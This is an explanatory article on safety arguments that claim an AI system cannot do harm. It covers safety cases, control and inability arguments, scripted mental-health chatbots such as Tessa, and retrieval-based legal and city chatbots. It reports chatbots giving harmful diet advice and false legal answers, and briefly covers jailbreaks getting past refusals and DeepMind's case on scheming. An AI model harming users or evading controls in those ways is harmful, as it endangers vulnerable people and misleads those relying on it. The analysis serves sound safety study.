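# Safety arguments that rest on what an AI system cannot do

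## What it means to argue that a system is safe because it cannot do harm

Developers often argue that an AI system is safe because it cannot do a particular harmful thing. This is a capability-limit argument. For example, the maker of a mental-health chatbot may tell customers that the chatbot only follows a script and so cannot invent dangerous advice. The developer of a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to produce its own, may tell a government that the model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon.

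Companies have made both claims. The therapy chatbot Woebot drew its replies from thousands of scripts that staff and researchers had written. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, called this safer for health care than generative AI, which tends to make things up, according to Gulf Today's *AI chatbots are here to help with your mental health* (2024). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes the claim about weakness for two models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download. OpenAI trained the larger model further to bring out dangerous skills and concluded that even then it did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. High is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards.

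The two claims rely on different kinds of limit. Woebot's was an external limit, which is set by something outside the model, such as a script, a missing permission or a sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to restrict which files, tools and networks a program can reach). OpenAI claimed an intrinsic limit, which exists when the model itself lacks the skill or knowledge to do something. Engineers build external limits and can inspect them, but they have to discover intrinsic ones, mostly by testing, because nobody programs a language model's abilities line by line.

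### Cannot, does not, is not permitted to

People use the word "cannot" loosely in these arguments. Strictly, a system cannot do something if no input and no amount of effort would get it to do so under the stated conditions. This differs from saying that the system does not do it, which describes its past behavior, and from saying that it is not permitted to, which describes a rule that is only as effective as its enforcement.

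A company's policy can combine limits on what a model can do with instructions about what it should do. *AI at Woebot Health* (Gallagher and Srinivasan, 2023), written by two of the company's managers when it began working with large language models, describes a design in which a model only sorts the user's message into one of a fixed set of categories. The system then shows the user content that a person wrote. The user cannot receive text the model made up, because the system never displays the model's output. In clinical studies, the company also let models compose replies, relying partly on prompts meant to keep them from diagnosing or giving medical advice. A model given such a prompt may still be able to produce a diagnosis.

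A clean record supports the claim that a system does not cause harm, but not the claim that it cannot. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the standards of safety engineering to AI and uses aircraft to illustrate this. An aeroplane is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because the test planes stayed in the air.

Product language uses the word "cannot" for different claims. "The assistant cannot read your email" may mean that it has no access to the mailbox, that it has been instructed not to read email, or that nobody has yet seen it do so.

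### The safety case

In several high-risk industries, a developer must write such reasoning down as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965 (Feakins and colleagues), and industries including aviation, rail and petrochemicals now use it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took up the idea for advanced AI in 2024. The burden of proof lies with the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is not.

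A safety case has three parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a firm wants to show that its document-summarising assistant is safe with confidential files. The claim is that the assistant cannot send files to anyone outside the firm. The evidence is the network configuration and a week of tests in which testers failed to make the assistant connect to the internet. The argument is that sending a file out requires an internet connection, which the assistant does not have.

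A sceptic might then point out that the assistant saves its summaries in a folder that another program copies to an outside server. Safety engineers call a specific doubt like this a defeater, because it would invalidate a step in the case if it were true. The firm must either answer it or narrow the claim. Buhl and colleagues also require a case to state its scope, which here would mean the assistant's version and the network it runs on.

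### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

The usual vocabulary for these arguments comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the possible reasons for thinking an AI system safe into four types and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. Inability means that the robber cannot steal the diamond, for example because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. Control means that the robber is restrained, for example by being in jail. Trustworthiness means that the robber is free and able to steal but does not. Deference means that the head of a security service says the diamond is safe and the owner takes that person's word. In the AI version, the security chief is another AI system that has earned enough credibility to judge the rest.

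Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold in any realistic setting. The system must be unable to do harm even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction, or if the model ran on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

Most everyday claims about what a system cannot do fail that condition. A sandboxed model can reach the network once the sandbox is removed, and a language model behind a script or a document search can write all sorts of other things once that layer is gone. "Sandboxed", "scripted" and "retrieval-only" are therefore control arguments, although their wording suggests inability. (A chatbot with no text-generating model is a partial exception, since removing its script leaves nothing that could compose a sentence.) The confusion is understandable, because a jailed robber is also incapable of reaching the diamond, and Clymer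 and colleagues use the word "incapable" in defining both types of argument.

The label matters in practice, partly because a control argument depends on the developer keeping hold of the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run them without the restrictions, so Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a precondition. A developer that publishes the weights cannot meet it, which is why OpenAI had to test gpt-oss-120b with the kinds of modifications a hostile user might make. The company also checked whether the release would add much to what other open models could already do in biology, and found that on most tests at least one of them scored at or near the same level. This comparison is not an inability argument, because a dangerous model would do just as well on it if equally dangerous models were already available.

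A control argument also includes an inability claim. To rely on a sandbox, a developer must show that neither the model nor its users can get around it, and Clymer and colleagues have the developer support this by the same steps as an inability argument. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* similarly observes that arguments from safeguards will usually still rest on some claim about what the system is too weak to do. A sandbox can therefore become less safe without anyone changing it, because the model inside has become more skilled.

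### Where the CSIRO taxonomy draws the line

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims, arguments and evidence that appear in safety cases. One class is capability-limited claims, which they divide into control-based and intrinsic claims. Control-based claims rest on design choices, such as preventing the system from sending commands to physical equipment or reaching outside databases, letting it run only approved tools, or limiting it to text. Intrinsic claims rest on properties of the model, such as having no knowledge outside an approved domain or no goals that last beyond a session.

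Lee and colleagues count a model's trained refusal of a request as an intrinsic limit, and a filter around the model that blocks the request as a control-based one. Clymer and colleagues instead treat resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into breaking its rules) as a matter of trustworthiness. That seems the better placement, because a model that refuses to explain something may still have the knowledge, and Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that users easily got past refusals. Lee and colleagues offer a sample intrinsic argument that a system could not cause serious harm however anyone modified it. They support it with refusals across tested scenarios, which cannot justify a conclusion about modified versions of the model.

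The "knowledge-limited" claim raises a similar problem. The example is a system that cannot retrieve or deduce anything outside an approved knowledge base. In many products, that knowledge base is a set of documents from which software fetches passages for the model to read, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents are stored outside the model, which still keeps whatever else it learned in training.

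The table sets common claims against both schemes. Lee and colleagues intend their categories to overlap, so the last column gives the nearest fit.

| Claim | What enforces it | Argument type | CSIRO class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It only follows a script" | Software that shows only prepared replies | Control | Control-based |
| "It runs in a sandbox" | Isolation from files, tools and networks | Control | Control-based |
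| "It answers only from our documents" | Retrieval software and instructions | Control | Intrinsic (knowledge-limited) |
| "It refuses harmful requests" | Training | Trustworthiness | Intrinsic |
| "It is too weak to help build a weapon" | Nothing; the skill is missing | Inability | Intrinsic |

Some measures do not fit neatly into either scheme. Clymer and colleagues classify unlearning, in which developers erase dangerous knowledge from a model, as a control measure, although the limit it creates is inside the model.

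### Why developers reach for these arguments

If a system cannot do harm, its developer does not have to show that it has good aims, which nobody yet knows how to do for advanced models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's case that its model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims "avoids the harder problem of proving alignment directly". Clymer and colleagues thought that trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems would probably need fundamental research advances, whereas a company could test for dangerous capabilities immediately. They rated such tests strong on practicality and on the confidence they could give, but weak on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

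These arguments also look testable. A developer can give the model a hard task, watch it fail and publish the score. AISI describes inability as the implicit argument whenever capability tests are used to show that a system is safe. But a failed task shows only that the test did not find the capability. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases tend to present a system as safe because the developer could not find a problem at the point of deployment, which they consider insufficient in any other safety-critical industry. The complaint applies more strongly to intrinsic limits than to external ones, because a developer can explain how a sandbox is supposed to contain a model, but a model's weakness usually has no design behind it to examine.

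### The general form of the argument

Any complete capability-limit argument has four steps: naming the harm, listing every way the system could cause it, showing that the system can't cause it in any of those ways, and showing that this will remain true. These steps condense the standard structure that Clymer and colleagues give for inability arguments, and they apply to a scripted chatbot as well as a frontier model.

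Naming the harm means saying what would count as failure and how much risk of it is too much. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Product claims are rarely so explicit, and the harm they name can be narrower than the harm customers care about. For example, a script addresses the danger that a chatbot will make things up, but a user in distress cares about getting bad advice, whether or not it was made up.

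The routes to harm come from a threat model, a stated account of who or what could cause the harm and by what steps. With the chatbot, one route is invented text. Another is an approved reply at the wrong moment, which the reporter for Scientific American's *AI Therapy Bots Have Risks and Benefits and More Risks* got while trying out Woebot. Clinicians had vetted every sentence, but the software still had to choose among them. With a frontier model, the list is open-ended because users can add a scaffold (software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts), which can open routes that did not exist when the developer wrote the list. Clymer and colleagues concede that testers will always miss some routes. They ask the developer to show that its testers search about as well as the likely attackers would.

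How to show that a route to harm is closed depends on the kind of limit. For an external limit, developers inspect the barrier and attack it. For an intrinsic limit, the direct test is often too dangerous to run, so they use proxy tasks, chosen so that failing them is evidence that the system can't do the real thing. For instance, a system might earn money online and copy itself from server to server, so Clymer and colleagues suggest checking whether it can even open an account on an online job marketplace. Success shows that the ability exists, but failure is much weaker evidence of inability, since the testers may not have got the model's best performance out of it. Getting that performance is known as elicitation, and it takes up much of any serious inability argument. AISI's template for cyberattack skills follows this pattern.

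The system must also remain unable to do the harm for as long as it is in use. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, plus some further training. Once the system has used up that margin, the developer must write a new case. Scripted systems can change too, and Gulf Today reported that Woebot was testing generative models by March 2024. The reviewers of DeepMind's case point out that the problem is more awkward for frontier developers, who are working to add some of the abilities that would invalidate the argument because those abilities also make a product more useful.

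## Scripted systems that can only give prepared answers

In a rule-based chatbot, people have written both the replies and the rules for choosing among them. Developers still build such systems for sensitive work. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of one for people waiting for eating-disorder treatment. The safety claim is that the chatbot can give only replies that people wrote for it. When that is true, it is the strongest of the external limits.

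### How a rule-based chatbot works

The chatbot is always in one of a fixed number of states, each a point in the conversation, such as just after it has asked the user to set a goal. When the user answers, the software matches the answer to one of that state's options. The match is exact if the user taps a button, but for typed text the software looks for keywords or uses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Each option has a rule, called a transition, that gives the next state and the prepared reply.

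Suppose a chatbot has 40 states with 6 options each. That makes 240 transitions. A clinician who spends two minutes on each can read them all in a working day, and a tester can trigger every one. A language model that writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could produce 50,000^100 sequences, or about 10^470. Almost all of them would be gibberish, but even if only one in 10^400 made sense, about 10^70 would be left to read, so testers can only take samples.

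The figure of 240 counts individual steps rather than whole conversations. Ten answers in a row can take 6^10 routes through the chatbot, about 60 million, and a reply that suits one route may be wrong on another. The figure also counts the options but leaves out the messages people type. The software has to match an unlimited variety of messages to six options, and reading the script will not show whether it picks the right one. The inspection supports only the narrow claim that no user will see a sentence that is not on the list.

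It is hard to make a scripted system say anything other than its prepared answers, even with a jailbreak, because the program cannot compose sentences. The exceptions are small. For instance, many scripts insert the user's name into a reply, so whatever the user enters as a name will appear there.

### Tessa

The claim that a scripted system can only give prepared answers failed publicly in 2023 with a chatbot called Tessa. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had funded Tessa's development and offered it to the public. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues turned an existing online course into eight scripted conversations on subjects such as exercise, bingeing and images in the media, as they describe in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022). The company X2AI, later called Cass, supplied the software platform.

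The researchers also ran a randomised trial, in which 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either used the chatbot or went on a waiting list. Concern about weight and shape fell further in the chatbot group, by about 0.2 standard deviations at both three and six months. The effect is small but meaningful given how little the program costs to run.

The trial tested a version of the chatbot that had only prewritten replies. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails." NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, likewise told TheWrap for *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* that the arrangement with the vendor left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

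In 2022, however, Cass had added what it called an enhanced question-and-answer feature. It used generative AI, so Tessa could now compose answers that nobody had written or approved. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had herself had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon gave her weight-loss tips, including a weekly target and a daily calorie limit. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and the charity took the chatbot down within 24 hours.

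Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that the change was part of NEDA's contract. Whoever was right, NEDA was relying on a limit that another company could remove, and Thompson did not know that Cass had removed it. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature earlier in 2023, but Thompson did not know which incident he meant.

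An older complaint dates from October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating-disorders charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Rauws told Michigan Public that this text came from the script and had nothing to do with generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. The vendor and the designers disagreed about what the script contained. If Rauws was right, somebody had put a harmful sentence into the script, and a system that can only give prepared answers will repeat such a sentence.

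*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* questions whether Tessa was ever truly rule-based, citing a proprietary AI algorithm in the original version and the chatbot's inappropriate replies. Chan and colleagues themselves call Tessa a hybrid, but the algorithm only judged whether a user's message was positive, negative or unclear, to help choose among prepared replies. They also list the algorithm as a remedy for the inappropriate replies, which suggests that the plain script caused them. The original Tessa could therefore give only prepared replies, as its designers claimed, although its choice of reply was harder to check than a simple table of rules would have been.

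### Approved sentences in the wrong place

A scripted chatbot can still give an approved reply in the wrong context. Chan and colleagues found many such cases when they reviewed 52,129 comments that 2,409 people had sent to Tessa by May 2020, well before the generative upgrade. When Tessa asked one user for a few things that made them feel good about themselves, the user replied that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa told them to keep on recognising their great qualities. When Tessa asked another user for a small healthy-eating goal, the user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa suggested a pat on the back for the hard work.

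The writers had expected cooperative answers and prepared praise for them. They replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and added replies for negative answers. The chatbot would now thank the user who wrote "Don't eat" for taking the time to think about the question. The researchers acknowledge that this reply no longer directly rewards the answer but still does not address it. A clinician reading the list of replies would probably approve the new sentence, because the fault is in what the chatbot fails to say.

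The platform also raised false alarms. One user wrote that negative conversations about her body were only hurting her, and the word "hurting" set off the crisis module, which asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but the conversation looped until she wrote "I broke the bot" and left for good. The team switched off other keyword triggers but kept this one, accepting some false alarms in case it caught a real emergency.

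The repairs seem to have helped. In the 26,305 comments that arrived after 10 March 2020, reviewers found only a few minor errors. But they used their own judgment instead of a scoring guide, and the team did not measure how well the reviewers agreed.

Journalists found worse failures in products already on the market. In 2018 the BBC tested the mental-health chatbots Woebot and Wysa, which then relied on scripted replies and were supposed to flag dangerous situations. According to *2.3.1 Safety*, a case study of the episode, the tester wrote as a 12-year-old who was being sexually abused, and neither app told the child to seek emergency help. England's Children's Commissioner said that the apps were not fit for purpose for children and young people. HerFamily reported that a message about self-induced vomiting to lose weight drew the reply "Sounds like a lot going on!" A reporter's spot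 checks cannot establish a failure rate, but the messages were blunt, and a child who only hinted at abuse would presumably have fared no better.

Wysa did badly in later tests. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* rates it an unacceptable risk for teenagers, partly because it celebrated eating-disorder behaviors. But the app may have changed a lot since 2018, so the rating is evidence about the current product, not about scripted systems.

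### What people take a script to be

People also tend to credit a script with more understanding than it has. The classic example is ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's words into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

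This matters for safety because it affects who uses a system and what they expect from it. In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it was closing the helpline and would begin moving to AI-assisted technology, naming Tessa. But the researchers had designed Tessa for women at risk of an eating disorder, not for people who already had one. Their screening survey excluded anyone who appeared to have a disorder and gave them information about treatment, including how to reach NEDA's helpline. Thompson later said the charity had not meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection as the helpline.

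So even when it worked as intended, the original script had no trial evidence behind it for many of the people who might have called the helpline. Chan and colleagues warned users in the introduction that nobody was moderating the chat in real time and that the chatbot would say things that might seem off. That warning is much less useful to someone in a crisis than to someone working through a prevention course.

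### Legal exemptions for limited systems

Some laws impose fewer requirements on systems with narrow functions, so a developer's description of a system's limits can determine which rules apply. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. LegiScan's text of *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the system only has to be capable of meeting those needs, even if its developer didn't design it to do so.

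As signed in 2025, the law makes three exceptions, which depend in turn on how a system is used, what it does, and what it cannot do. A customer-service bot is exempt if a business uses it only for that or for similar purposes, such as technical assistance, though the bot may run on a model that can talk about anything. A stand-alone voice assistant is exempt if it does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions or generate outputs likely to stir the user's emotions. A video-game character is exempt if it is limited to replies about the game and "cannot discuss topics related to mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct" or keep up a conversation about anything else. A scripted character can easily meet that condition. A character that runs on a language model would need some barrier around the model, and the developer would have to know that the barrier worked.

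A purely scripted chatbot may fall outside SB 243 even if none of these exceptions applies. The law defines artificial intelligence as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs, and a program that follows handwritten rules arguably does not infer anything. If so, the law would not require a scripted mental-health bot to have a crisis procedure, although the BBC's tests found scripted bots failing to handle crises.

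Under SB 243, operators decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exception, without having to submit evidence or obtain approval first. A user injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a court might eventually examine the limit, but only after someone had been harmed. Even then, it may not be obvious whether an exception applies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that compliance may depend on subjective interpretation, for example of what repeated contact with a customer amounts to. In July 2026 three industry groups were still describing SB 243 as not fully implemented, interpreted or enforced, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026).

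California added to these rules in September 2026. SB 867, a law about chatbots in toys, amended the section that contains the definitions, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). Another new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is more relevant to the problem with Tessa. From July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. A substantial modification is any update that materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs, which would cover a new generative feature. Independent audits must follow by 2029, although operators with annual revenue under $500 million do not need one until 2032. But SB 1119 defines a companion chatbot using the same section as SB 243, so a bot that falls outside the definition is also exempt from the assessments and audits.

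A law on customer-service bots, as given in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), bars businesses with revenue above $500 million from passing such a bot off as human and requires them to let customers reach a person. It does not require anyone to test what the bot can say.

The European Union's AI Act instead looks mainly at what the provider intends a system to do. It places strict duties on high-risk systems, including many of those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk areas if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of several conditions, such as being intended for a narrow procedural task like sorting incoming documents into categories. A system that profiles people cannot be exempted. Systems that only follow handwritten rules mostly fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI depends on inference.

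Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider again makes the initial judgment, but it must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market, enter the system in an EU database and show the documentation to national authorities if they ask. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that mislabelled it to avoid the rules. The Act requires more of the provider than California does, though nobody has to check the reasoning before release. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026, and no longer requiring exempt systems to be entered in the database. Both changes needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Without those entries, outsiders would find it hard to learn which providers had claimed the exemption.

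### What a proper check contains

The law leaves most of the checking to the companies involved, so an organisation that buys a scripted chatbot has to do much of it itself. It should start with the complete list of replies and the rules that select them. The list must include any modules the vendor shares across its products, because Tessa's crisis module and its response to swearing both came from X2AI's wider platform. With a dated list, NEDA could have quickly settled the argument about healthy snacks.

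The buyer also needs to know that nothing in the product composes text. The message logs are a better test of this than a written assurance from the vendor. In a scripted system, every message that a user received must match an entry on the list, apart from slots such as the user's name. A short program can check the logs every night, and a single unexplained message disproves the claim. Checking each message before it appears, and blocking any that does not match, would be better still. Such a check, under NEDA's control, would have stopped newly composed diet advice whatever the contract allowed.

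A product can pass this test and still use a language model to sort users' messages, as in the design that Woebot's managers described. The choice of reply then needs its own test, as it does in any chatbot that accepts typed messages. Testers can write disclosures of abuse, self-harm and disordered eating, some direct and some oblique, and send each one in every state. For the chatbot with 40 states, 25 messages make 1,000 tests, and a clinician could read the results in a few days. Users will still write things the testers didn't anticipate, so someone has to keep reading transcripts. Chan and colleagues spent no more than 60 hours on this over six months.

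All of this has to happen again whenever the vendor updates the product, even if the change is small, and the contract should require notice before each update. In January 2020 Tessa's team added a reminder for users who had not entered an identification number. The update broke the opt-out function, and the chatbot went on messaging people who had told it to stop. Changes to language models are harder to check, because a model has no list of replies to compare.

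## Retrieval-only systems that answer from documents and take no actions

A scripted chatbot can answer only the questions its writers anticipated. Many organisations therefore have a language model write replies based on a fixed set of documents, such as a company's policies or a library of court decisions. Vendors and customers often call such a system retrieval-only.

The label combines two safety claims: that the system cannot output anything that is not in the documents, and that it cannot do anything except answer, because it has no tools for sending messages or changing files. One claim can hold without the other. For example, only the first is true of a search engine that shows exact passages and can also email them to colleagues. Both claims describe external limits, so a developer should be able to point to whatever enforces them, but most retrieval products have nothing that enforces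 the first.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant whether unused holiday carries over to next year. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first searches the company's documents for the few passages that best match the question. It may look for shared words or compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that "holiday" can match "annual leave". The software then combines an instruction, the passages and the question into a single input, and the language model writes an answer.

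An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a study from Bloomberg, write the last step as a formula:

r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q)

Here q is the question, D_k is the set of k passages, and i is an instruction such as "only use the following documents". The symbol ⊕ means joining texts, G is the language model, and r is its response. Without retrieval, the same model G receives a different instruction i′ and no passages, so the formula is r = G(i′ ⊕ q).

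A language model writes by giving every word (strictly, every word fragment) in its vocabulary a probability, choosing one, and repeating the process. The passages about annual leave make some words more likely but rule none out, so the model can still write anything it could have written without them. Only the instruction and whatever training the model has had in following such instructions keep it to the documents.

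An and colleagues tested how well models follow an instruction to answer only from the documents they are given. They gave 11 models 445 harmless questions that Wikipedia can answer, each with five random, irrelevant passages, and told the models to use only those passages. A model that followed the instruction would have got every question wrong. Llama-3-8B answered 0.3% correctly and GPT-4o 2.9%, but Phi-3 Medium answered 28.8% correctly and Llama-2-70B 21.1%, which they could only have done by using what they had learned in training. A model can add false or dangerous material from its training in the same way.

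A search tool that returns only exact passages, by contrast, cannot return anything that is not in the documents, because software copies each passage from a file. It can still mislead people by returning last year's policy, or a rule without the exception in the next paragraph.

Developers can combine the two designs. The model reads the passages and outputs only the numbers of the relevant ones, and the software prints those passages from the file, so the user never sees text the model wrote. The drawback is that the user has to read the passages and work out the answer, which most customers want the product to do for them.

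### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Legal publishers made the first claim prominently. A hallucination, in the usual loose sense, is something false that a model makes up. Lawyers had reason to worry about hallucinations after a New York judge penalised two lawyers in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The start-up Casetext said that its CoCounsel assistant did not make up facts because it could only answer from reliable sources, such as a database of case law, or not answer at all. Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw, bought Casetext in 2023 and said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content.

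In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these products with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so nobody could accuse them of picking ones that produced errors. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on a particular court or date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption that a good answer would correct.

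The researchers read every answer themselves. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the product declined to respond or gave no source. The last column of the table gives the hallucinated share of all answers except the incomplete ones.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
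| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

With retrieval, all three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without it. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low largely because it gave no usable answer to most questions. When it did give a definite answer, it was wrong nearly half the time.

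LexisNexis could defend its slogan by reading it narrowly, as a promise only that each citation links to a real document. A citation can meet that standard and still be wrong. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case that a different judge had decided. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court had held. Such errors can be harder to catch than an invented case, because the link works and the lawyer has to read the decision to find the problem.

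The products list the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could often tell which step had gone wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI. For example, it answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" from a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated idea. In Westlaw's tool, poor retrieval contributed to 20% of the hallucinations and reasoning errors to 61%. (A hallucination could have several causes.) Westlaw's search had often found relevant material that the model then misread, and a better search engine would not fix those errors.

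Magesh and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose and did not offer their figures as the error rate of everyday legal research. This caveat matters to a lawyer deciding how far to trust a product. It matters much less for judging the vendors' original claim that a system cannot make things up, because one invented statement is enough to disprove it.

### What the vendors did next

LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) compares old and new versions of the vendors' web pages. LexisNexis changed the title of a post from "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" to one that promises "Trustworthy" citations, and removed the opening paragraph that repeated the hallucination-free claim. Thomson Reuters now talks of reducing hallucinations and asks users to verify everything. Harvey, a newer competitor, seems never to have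 promised perfection and published its own hallucination rate in 2024. At least one lawyer took the original wording at face value, quoted the LexisNexis post to a court to explain a faulty filing, and was fined $3,500.

LLRX also calls the 2024 study outdated and says that current tools are much better. That is probably right, since the vendors have replaced both the models and the products, but comparable measurements are hard to find. *From Process to Evidence*, a July 2026 survey of the field, notes that empirical tests of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that the existing tests measure different things.

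In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed a lawyer from a drug-trafficking case over two briefs drafted with CoCounsel. The briefs included quotations that do not appear in any legal authority, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* (2026). Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* adds that the main brief misrepresented what two real cases had held, and that the lawyer had only recently started using the product and did not check its work properly. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that a product whose original maker had said it did not make up facts could still produce a draft with made-up quotations in 2026.

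Courts also see many errors that a working link conceals. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. The tracker covers every kind of AI tool, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most of the matters involve people representing themselves. The counts are therefore little evidence of how often the products built for lawyers fail.

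### New York's MyCity chatbot

Members of the public are less able than lawyers to check an answer, and they may have more reason to trust one from a government. In 2023 New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot for business owners that ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. In 2024 reporters at The Markup and The City found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in New York.

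The answer about tips shows that giving a model official documents does not stop it from drawing false conclusions from them. According to Wilkins, in *Fight City Hall*, the chatbot set out information from the city and then drew the wrong conclusion from it. The chatbot also told a shop owner that the shop could refuse cash, although the city had banned cashless stores in 2020.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that the city added a notice telling visitors not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. The notice may have protected the city, but a shop owner who needs to know whether to accept cash has little use for an answer that the city says not to rely on. In December 2025 the New York City Comptroller (2025) found that the chatbot still had not provided consistently accurate or reliable information.

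Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it had cost about half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026). The city has since discontinued it, as VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* reports.

### Safe documents and unsafe answers

A developer might expect carefully chosen documents to keep dangerous material out of a system's answers, even if the system makes some mistakes. An and colleagues tested this on the same 11 models with 5,592 questions that a model should not answer, covering 16 kinds of harm such as malware and disinformation. Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and another model judged whether each answer was safe.

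Eight of the 11 models became much less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. Telling the models they could also use their own knowledge made almost no difference to the results, which again suggests that the instruction to use only the documents did little to restrict them.

Dangerous information in the Wikipedia paragraphs can explain only some of the unsafe answers. It appeared for just 5.3% of the questions, and when all five paragraphs were safe, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. GPT-4o did so 11.4% of the time, compared with 3.6% without documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate hardly changed, going from 0.3% to 0.7%.

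The researchers read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police using GPS trackers to follow cars into advice on escaping a pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details that were not in the documents. An and colleagues guess that this happens because safety training mostly teaches models to refuse questions asked without documents, and a request to summarise sources looks different.

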